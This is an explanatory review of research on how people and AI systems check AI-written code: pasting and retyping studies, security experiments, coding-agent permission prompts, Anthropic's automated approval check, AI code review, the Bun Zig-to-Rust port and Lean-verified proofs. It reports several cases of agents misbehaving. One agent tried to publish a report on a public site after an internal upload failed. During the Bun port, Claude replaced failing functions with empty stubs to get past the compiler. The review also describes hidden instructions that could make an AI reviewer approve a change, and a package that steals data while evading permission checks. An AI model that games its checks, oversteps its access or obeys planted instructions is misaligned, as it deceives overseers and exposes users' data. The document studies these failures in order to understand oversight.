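Reordering lines took 1,055 seconds per task, about as long as typing over them, so time spent on the code does not explain the results. Students had to work out how the lines fitted together to reorder them, but only had to hit the right keys to type over them.

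However, none of the improvements was statistically significant. The result for explaining each step first had a p-value of 0.058, above the threshold of 0.007 that the researchers had set because they were making seven comparisons. They estimated that they would have needed 153 participants to detect effects of this size.

A second study gave the idea less support. Its 42 students each tried three approaches: using the code immediately, explaining each step in their own words before seeing it, and predicting values with some explanation. On later tasks without AI, they averaged 57.6 after using the code immediately, 55.0 after explaining first and 64.3 after predicting values, with no significant difference. Explaining first no longer had an advantage, though it still took nearly twice as long as using the code immediately.

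Explaining steps may have helped students judge their own ability. The correlation between their confidence and their later scores was 0.26 after explaining steps, compared with 0.16 after using the code immediately. Both correlations are weak, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Making people check code in one way may lead them to check it less in others. In the first study, students who could use the code immediately ran it an average of 3.9 times before moving on, while those who had predicted its values ran it an average of 0.6 times afterwards. Running it less may have been reasonable, since they had already watched it run, but that was on an example chosen for them, and they may have tried fewer of their own.

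### Code that will not paste

A more recent idea is to make pasting fail. *Do Not Copy/Paste* (Olatunji, Klein and Djire, 2026) tested an assistant that hid invisible characters in its code, so it looked normal but usually would not run when pasted. In a pilot with 18 people, those who received this code reported editing it much more than those who received ordinary code. On the first of two tasks, they rated their editing 4.00 out of 5, compared with 1.00 in the other group, and their understanding 4.50, compared with 3.00. They also needed more attempts to complete both tasks.

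Participants may have needed those attempts to remove the invisible characters, which have nothing to do with whether the code is right. Someone could remove them by retyping the code without thinking about its logic. Olatunji and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the extra effort reflected thought or just a search for a workaround. They did not measure learning or error detection. Such a barrier also works only when a person transfers the code, so it would not affect agents that edit files themselves.

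### Looking back at the surrounding program

The tasks so far involved short, self-contained programs. Programmers at work more often change existing software, where code that is correct on its own can still break something elsewhere. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. The students added the first feature without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that suggests code in the editor and answers questions in a chat window.

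With Copilot, the students took about half as long on the first part of the work and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2. But their understanding of the application did not improve. They scored 52% on a comprehension test without Copilot and 48% with it, not a significant difference. They should have had an advantage with Copilot, because by then they had already spent half an hour in the same application. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but got only 5 of the 15 comprehension points, and described copying and pasting the AI's first solution.

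The researchers then split the students by their comprehension scores with Copilot and compared recordings of how they had worked:

| Behaviour with Copilot | Higher comprehension (8 students) | Lower comprehension (7 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Switches from writing code to viewing code | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Share of time writing code | 20.6% | 10.7% |
| Share of time reading Copilot's responses | 8.2% | 24.0% |

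"Writing code" included pasting it and accepting Copilot's suggestions, so the higher-scoring students were not necessarily typing more by hand. They differed from the others by going back more often to look at the program's code after adding to it. Students who spent more time reading Copilot's responses scored lower, perhaps because a response shows the new code but not all the code it has to work with.

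Looking back at the code may have improved students' understanding, but students who understood more may also have known better where to look. With only 15 people, the study cannot separate these explanations. But it suggests that programmers can paste code and still inspect it, if they do so in the program where the code will run.

### Understanding code and catching its errors

These studies mostly measured understanding rather than how well people catch errors. Someone who understands Trio is more likely to see why a Trio program fails, but a programmer could follow every line of the "/safedir" function and still not think of an address with two dots in it. Someone who learns nothing about Trio from retyping a program might still notice a misspelt name while typing. The similar quiz scores for pasting and retyping therefore do not rule out that retyping helps people catch some kinds of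 error.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues came closest to testing this with a group of students who had to find and fix three or four errors that an AI had deliberately added. The students found this more frustrating than using the code right away, and many said the errors confused them. But the students could ask the software to point out the faulty lines, and the researchers measured how well they programmed afterwards, not how many errors they found unaided. For the other groups, the researchers assumed the AI's code was correct. A direct test would plant errors in suggested code and randomly assign programmers to paste it, retype it or adapt it.

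Security experiments provide some evidence about errors, because researchers count the flaws that remain in the finished code. Perry and colleagues gave 33 people an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and had 14 others work without AI. They analysed five tasks:

| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
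| Restricting access to a folder | 12% | 29% |
| Adding an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Formatting a number | 21% | 14% |

The AI users did worse on four of the five tasks but were more confident that their answers were secure. Across all the tasks, the effect fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers accounted for people's experience (p = 0.056).

Among people with AI, 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything the AI had suggested. This fits the idea that adapting code leads people to fix it, but the figure also includes people who largely ignored the AI. People who know more about security may also both edit more and write safer code. On the database task, participants with security experience copied about 7% of the AI's suggestions, while those without it copied 25%. On the signing task, both groups copied about 16%, and only one of the 33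 people with AI produced a secure answer. Even people with security experience may not have recognised the flaw in the signing code.

Other experiments have not consistently found that AI makes code less secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two. Before Perry and colleagues' study, Sandoval and colleagues compared 58 students working with or without AI. Those with AI introduced at most 10% more critical security flaws. Asare and colleagues found that Copilot improved security on a harder problem and made no significant difference on an easier one. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) assigned 159 developers to work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. Security did not differ significantly between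 the three groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code.

Mousavi and colleagues' own experiment shows that writing code by hand can offer little protection. They asked 44 professional developers to complete one task with Copilot and another without it, and told them that security would count. On the harder task, connecting an application to a user's Gmail account, Copilot raised the share who produced working code from 45% to 91%. But nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, with or without AI. On the easier task, setting up a secure connection to a server, no one's code checked that the server's name matched its security certificate, so an attacker could impersonate the server.

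Few developers realised that their code had a security problem. On the easier task, three of the 22 who worked without Copilot said their solution was insecure, as did one of the 22 who used it. The others who worked without Copilot wrote every line themselves, but this did not lead them to look for a danger they apparently did not know about. One developer asked Copilot to review its code for security but finished the task without acting on the recommendations.

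Pasting can even improve security if the pasted code is better than what the programmer would have written. Jost and colleagues cite a study of password storage by Naiakshina and colleagues in which copying and pasting had a positive effect. A developer who replaces a sound method with a weaker one of their own makes the program worse, even if they think carefully about the change.

In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025), 76 freelance developers wrote code to store passwords. For three of the four groups, the researchers rigged an AI assistant to suggest MD5, an outdated method that makes stolen passwords easy to crack. Security prompts, warnings and official guidelines made developers more aware of the problem, but 32% of those told that the AI's recommendations were insecure still accepted a weak solution,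 often confident that it was safe.

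## Coding agents: accepting finished changes and approving actions

In the experiments on suggested code, programmers still put the AI's code into the program themselves, even if they only pasted it. A *coding agent*, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, does this itself. Suppose a gym's booking program lets members reserve the same class twice. A programmer describes the problem, and the agent searches the files for the booking code, changes it and runs the program's tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, changes the code again and reruns the tests. Once the tests pass, it returns the change as a *diff*, a list of the lines it added and removed.

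The agent also gets the feedback that used to go to the programmer. In Shen and Tamkin's study, participants who worked without AI seemed to learn about debugging from their own errors, but an agent often fixes its errors before anyone sees them.

The programmer can check the code in the diff, but while producing it the agent may also run commands, read files, install software and connect to other services. These actions can cause harm that the diff doesn't show. An agent that deleted the gym's customer records during testing could still return a correct two-line fix. The programmer can review code at any time before it goes into use, but actions take effect immediately, so many agents pause and ask for approval first through a *permission prompt*, often while the programmer is busy with something else.

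### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* tested how well people review an agent's finished code. Its 36 participants, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate, each completed six short programming tasks. They had to use an agent, which wrote code directly into the file. They could then read, edit and run the code, question the agent, and rerun the automatic checks that the code had to pass before they could move on. The researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functions and could miss errors.

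The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but did not meet all the requirements.

One task was to work out what each member of a gym owed. Approved charges count towards the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges have no effect. The faulty code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. With some invented amounts, the results would be:

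| Entries for one member | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $20 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

A check that uses only entries like those in the top two rows will always pass. Running the code exposes the defect only if someone thinks to try a refund. Nine of the 12 participants who received this faulty code fixed it. In another task, merging overlapping class times in the same room, only one of 12 fixed the defect. The code also merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". The billing task explicitly included refunds, which may have made them easier to think of than a class that starts exactly when another ends.

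Overall, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, a rate of 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had rarely accepted the code without looking any further:

| What the participant did | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
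| Looked into a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most of the failures came from checking the wrong thing. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or to handle special cases, without working out what those cases were. One who succeeded had noticed that the supplied example never tested a requirement to ignore capital letters, so they tested it themselves. The five participants who produced evidence of a defect did not recognise it, much like some of Manzey's students, who opened the right values but did not register what they showed.

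Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of this gap may be the time it took to repair the defect after finding it. But participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62%, compared with 43%), and they may have used the pauses to read the code or think about what could go wrong. This doesn't suggest that typing helps people find errors. Nobody in the experiment had to write the code by hand, though, so it can't show whether people who did would have avoided these defects. Someone writing the class scheduler by hand could easily make the same mistake with back-to-back classes.

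Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

### After a visible failure

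People may check more carefully after they have seen the agent fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. That single success may have been enough to make them less careful again.

This evidence is weak because only six people contributed to the lower figure and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Participants also fixed about 40% of silent defects whether these came before or after a visible failure, so seeing a failure did not help overall. But in Manzey's second experiment, people who had seen the aid fail still checked more after a long run of correct diagnoses. The results may differ because the automatic checks in *Looks Fine to Me* had caught the visible failure. Participants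 could have concluded that the checks would catch bad code, when they needed to learn that the checks could miss it.

Participants may have learned more from seeing their own missed defects. Halfway through the session, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of them recognised the defect. Some of this improvement could have come from practice. Participants' confidence in the code they handed in barely changed.

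### Looking longer at code labelled as AI-written

An eye-tracking experiment complicates the conclusion these results might suggest, that people are careless with AI-written code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. Some sections were labelled as written by an AI tool and shown with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. People had written all the code, and the researchers had added faults. Some participants saw a section with the label and others saw the same section without it, so any difference came from what they believed about the code or from the label itself.

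Participants looked longer at code with the label. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one complex 25-line section, but there was little difference for very short sections. Khojah and colleagues measured thoroughness by the length of participants' eye movements, because shorter movements suggest closer reading. Many participants said they reviewed AI-written code more thoroughly, but the length of their eye movements did not change.

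That measure may not be a good indicator of whether people find errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants made shorter eye movements on the tasks where they fixed a silent defect. But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, the length of eye movements did not differ reliably between the two tasks. Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many faults their participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

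The prompt in the label gave reviewers something to check the code against. Seven of the 32 treated it as a requirement, and some of them compared the code with the prompt to see whether the AI had done what it was asked. Pilots in the MIT experiment similarly caught more routing errors when a map displayed the new route beside the old one. But a prompt helps only if it mentions the requirement that the code breaks. For example, a prompt to merge "overlapping classes" would leave unclear what to do with classes that run back to back.

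### Better programs and weaker understanding

Programmers who use agents can finish with better code that they understand less well. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. They randomly assigned some students an agent that edited the code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

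Students with the agent worked faster and met more of the requirements. The researchers then asked them about their own programs:

| Question | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements does your code contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part of your code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

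Guessing would give 50% on the question about the two snippets, so students with the agent could barely recognise their own code. But they were just as good as students without it at predicting how a change would affect the website. They may have learned how the program behaved by trying it out, or that question may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

How the students accepted the agent's edits was related to how much they understood. Seven students accepted changes file by file at least some of the time, and their average score was 78%. Six sometimes accepted changes by sending the next prompt, and they averaged 62%. The seven had scored higher on a web programming test at the start, which may explain part of the gap. Their average was still lower than that of the students who used the chatbot.

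All the students then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. Both groups did about equally well. The agent had given its users a better program to start from, but they understood it less, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The experiment did not measure how well students could find errors, but it suggests that reading and accepting an agent's edits is a poor substitute for writing code if the aim is to understand it.

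### Changes from agents in shared projects

Outside the laboratory, the volume of code also makes review harder. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, half of them daily. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Some developers see this as a reason to give up human code review altogether. Half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

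When several people work on a program, a developer or an agent usually proposes a change in a *pull request*. Others can comment on it or ask for corrections before someone merges it into the shared program. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can *revert*, or undo, it. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared 37,623 pull requests that five agents and human developers opened in public projects between December 2024 and July 2025.

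| Author of the change | Share merged | Share of merged changes reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Human developers | 76% | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from the human developers. Suspicious security patterns, such as a password written into the program, were also less common in the agents' pull requests overall (2.9%) than in the human ones (4.6%). The agents therefore did not fill these projects with code that teams soon had to remove.

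But a revert requires someone to notice a problem, so these rates leave out defects that nobody noticed. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages that developers attach to later changes in the same file. This method misses changes that someone rewrote without calling it a revert, and may count reverts of other changes to that file. Users chose which agent to use for each task, so Codex may have had a low revert rate because people gave it simple jobs. The agents have also all changed a great deal since then.

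The review records are too patchy to show whether changes that people reviewed more closely caused less trouble. They exist for only 5% of the Codex pull requests, 51% of the Copilot ones and none of the human ones. Copilot's pull requests received an average of 3.6 human reviews. Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the other agents. They were also much larger, with a median of 495 lines compared with under 100 for each of the other agents.

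AI does much of the recorded review. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), agents alone reviewed 59% of the agent-written pull requests that had any recorded review. People alone reviewed 10%, and both took part in the rest. More than a quarter of people's comments were attempts to steer an agent. Someone may read a change without commenting, so a missing record doesn't prove that nobody read it.

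When people do review AI-written code, they may have to go over it more times. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which teams merged changes faster, and with fewer recorded reviews and comments, when the changes were co-written with AI. Both could be true if many AI-written changes get little or no review and the rest get a lot. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers are more careful, or just that the code needs more work.

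### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve the actions it takes while writing that code without close review. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, including running destructive commands, reading passwords or other secrets, and connecting to the internet. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant.

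The 61% includes developers who often skip close review for only one type of action, such as internet access, so it may make the problem sound worse than it is. For individual types of action, the share of all developers who often skipped close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet and connected services. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, because a developer who has seen the same harmless command many times has little reason to study it again. The figures are also self-reported, and developers may be less careful than they remember.

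Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. But developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without close review. They may be more careful in general, but it is also easier to check a list of changed lines than to predict what a command will do.

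In interviews and a survey, Salerno and colleagues found that developers decide on permissions by considering how risky an action is, whether it fits the task, and how familiar they are with the agent. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so an agent should not treat it as a lasting preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked fewer actions that went too far than either other method, and people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

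### Permission prompts and automatic approval

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this led to approval fatigue. Users could turn the prompts off or confine the agent to a *sandbox*, a closed environment where it can do little damage. Setting up a sandbox takes effort.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may read plans more closely than commands, or they may just have more preferences about how to do a job than about individual steps.

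To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that uses an AI model to judge each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

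The testers and the automated check tended to miss the same dangerous commands. The automated check let 116 through, and the testers caught only six of those. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16. Adding human review after the automated check would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. In practice, a human reviewer might do better if the automated check handled routine commands, leaving fewer prompts to read.

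These results call for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers were not working on projects they cared about. People may be quicker to approve deleting a folder in a test environment than in their own program. An automated check can also raise its catch rate by blocking more safe actions. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, so the check evidently lets most work proceed, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the blocks were mistaken.

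Evidence from real use is consistent with this but harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

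In August 2026 the automated check became the default for new sessions on most of Claude Code's individual and team plans. It lets safe actions proceed and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

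In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check stopped it and prompted the user to decide what to do. A programmer uploading the report by hand would probably have noticed that the second site was public, but someone reviewing only the agent's code would have had no reason to look at where the report was going.

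The programmer Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to approve every few steps is not safe, but notes that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants independent confirmation of the company's claims. He also describes an attack that might defeat any such check. The instructions for a software package tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, but the download tool secretly steals data. The command looks routine, so a person could read it carefully, or even type it, without seeing anything wrong.

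Many users had already stopped approving actions one by one. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. The old system of prompts is therefore a weak standard for judging the new one, because users can't catch a bad action through a prompt they never see.

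Experienced users also supervise agents differently. According to Anthropic figures reported by the technology news site The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of the agent's steps that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

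More frequent interruptions don't show that experienced users catch a larger share of errors. Someone who approves every action can reject a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Interruptions also work better for problems that develop slowly. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. A person watching an agent go in the wrong direction may have several minutes to stop it, but a command can delete a folder before anyone has finished reading the command. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited agents' actions, so many might have no record to check if an action did harm outside the code.

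## Programs and proofs too long to read

In Kraishan's data, Claude Code's pull requests had a median length of 495 lines, which a person can read in one sitting. AI systems now also produce programs and proofs that are millions of lines long. Reading 17 million lines at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. For work that long, people have to check something other than the full text.

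### Moving Bun to a new language

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. If they forget, the program wastes memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it can crash. The language Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, also rejects many memory mistakes.

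*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved all 535,496 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. He used an early version of the company's model Claude Fable 5, and the work cost about $165,000 at normal prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that kept Bun's structure and behaviour, so that the old program would show what the new one should do. He spent three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

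One copy of Claude translated each file and two others reviewed the result. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed that it would release memory while another library was still using it.

The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. Claude got rid of some of them by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. It also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner responded by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, rather than by repairing the code by hand. The problem stopped within hours.

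The most demanding check was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could run unchanged on both versions. On Linux it had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner waited until every test passed on all six platforms, and confirmed that the tests were really running. He also tried out commands himself, read much of the Zig and Rust code side by side, and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real differences.

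### What the checks missed

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. His team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One bug involved an assertion, a line that stops a program if something that should be true is false. This one also added a file to a list before checking the result. Zig always runs the whole line, but the Rust compiler leaves this kind of assertion out of the version that users receive. That version therefore never added the file, and web pages under development sometimes failed to update. The version developers use for testing still worked.

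Comparing the two programs line by line is a poor way to find this error, because the lines match. A person translating the code by hand could easily have made the same mistake. Nobody ported Bun by hand, so we don't know how many regressions a manual port would have had.

Another error was easier to see. Claude had replaced the old program's 2,048 with 64 and written in a comment that this was a stand-in until a later phase. The change cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A careful reader of that line could have asked whether the later phase ever happened.

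The 19 regressions are only the ones that someone noticed. To look for more, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks it. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review. About 4% of the Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot guarantee that the program handles memory correctly.

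Despite the regressions, users probably got a better program. The new version fixes 128 bugs that were still in the last Zig version. Claude Code has run on the port since June 2026, which Willison confirmed by inspecting his own copy. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the switch.

### The case for ending human code review

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that AI agents should take over most code review. In his view, people who review AI-written code give only the appearance of assurance. The code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort, so they approve it. Agents also produce code faster than people can review it, and the growing queue makes each review more of a formality.

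He proposes that an independent agent should inspect every change. People would step in when an agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. They would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable.

The criticism of human review fits the evidence from coding agents, where people fixed only 39% of silent defects. But Monperrus presents no new experiment showing that agents would do better. Much of his evidence is that agents can resolve most reported problems in a standard set of real software projects, which is a different task from finding problems nobody has reported. He also cites studies in which AI review comments were about as good as those of trained people.

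Asking people to handle flagged changes has another weakness, because an agent can't flag a defect it hasn't detected. Monperrus acknowledges that a model may silently approve bad code. He proposes requiring agreement between several agents, possibly based on different models, and training reviewers to report uncertainty. A fixed risk threshold avoids the problem for the changes it covers. For example, if every change to a payment system goes to a person, human review doesn't depend on the agent detecting a defect.

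AI review also creates a new way to attack a program. Someone could hide instructions in a comment that tell the reviewing agent to approve the change, and Monperrus notes that no complete defence exists.

### How AI reviewers compare with people

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, provide some evidence on how agents review code in practice. Their data are the same 278,790 conversations, from 300 public projects, that showed extra rounds of review for AI-generated code. They tracked what happened when a reviewer proposed replacement code:

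| Suggestions with replacement code | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| All suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Suggestions about defects | 616 | 33,019 |
| Share of those adopted | 53.7% | 16.7% |

Developers adopted a smaller share of the suggestions from AI reviewers than from human reviewers, but the AI reviewers made so many more that the adopted totals were about equal, at roughly 14,500 each. For defects, developers adopted about 5,500 suggestions from AI reviewers and 330 from human reviewers. These counts exaggerate the difference in how many defects each found, because human reviewers often describe a defect in words without writing the fix.

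The drawback is the time it takes to deal with bad suggestions. Developers rejected or ignored about five AI suggestions for each one they adopted. Of 383 sampled suggestions that they did not adopt, 28.7% were wrong. For another 24.0%, developers fixed the code in a different way, so the AI may have correctly identified a problem. Adoption rates therefore understate how often AI reviewers were right about a problem. They also don't measure the share of defects that AI reviewers caught, since nobody knows how many defects no reviewer found.

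People and AI also comment on different things. More than 95% of AI comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. People did this too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% of those on AI-written code were attempts to understand the change. One reviewer asked why the author was removing a component from a test. Such a question can reveal that the author misunderstood the task, even if the code contains no obvious fault. Monperrus expects agents to explain changes on request, but someone still has to think to ask.

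The data contain very little evidence on the arrangement Monperrus recommends. An AI agent reviewed AI-written code in only 928 of the conversations, and in 872 of those it reviewed its own code.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A second AI reviewer adds little if it misses the same errors as the first, just as Anthropic's testers caught few of the dangerous commands the automated check had let through. Monperrus accepts that a model may miss the kinds of security flaw it tends to write, and suggests using specialised security models. Neither he nor Zhong and colleagues measured how often this happens.

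Bun's reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code. Giving them only the changes kept the writer's reasoning from influencing them, but they would still share any gaps in its knowledge of Zig and Rust. The reviewers, Sumner and the tests all missed the 19 regressions, so we can't tell whether a different model would have caught more.

### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians can avoid relying on a reviewer's judgement by writing a proof in a language that a computer can check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that such a proof is spelled out down to the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular of these languages among mathematicians. Its *kernel*, a fairly small program, accepts or rejects each step.

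Take a proof that 10 is not prime, based on an earlier theorem that no even number greater than 2 is prime. In simplified form, the kernel does the following:

1. It looks up the earlier theorem, which it has already checked.
2. It puts 10 in place of the general number, which gives "if 10 is even and greater than 2, then 10 is not prime".
3. It checks the proofs that 10 is even and that 10 is greater than 2.
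4. It checks that the conclusion is exactly the statement to be proved.

If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel has checked every earlier theorem in the same way, back to a few *axioms*, which mathematicians accept without proof. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how they found it. An AI could make thousands of bad guesses, and the kernel would reject them all.

People used to write formal proofs by hand. Hales reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic used AI to produce a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

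### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that every point where the function equals zero has a real part of ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, without a paper.

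One day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it met four conditions:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
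4. Every step of the proof is valid.

Computers did most of the work on the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof file. Two tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate copy of the statement that used only Mathlib. Several checkers then went through the raw file, which contained no code that could interfere with them.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes some of these checks. One checker accepted the whole proof in three minutes and 15 seconds on a powerful computer. Another check confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that assumes the hypothesis as a new axiom. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so the same family of models helped write and check the proof. But he published the files and commands, so anyone with a large enough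 computer can repeat the checks without AI.

Getting access to such a computer can be difficult. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes its writer's attempt to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which failed because he ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

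### Reading the statement

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is 3 or more. A careless version that lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any of Lean's natural numbers compiles but is false, because those numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

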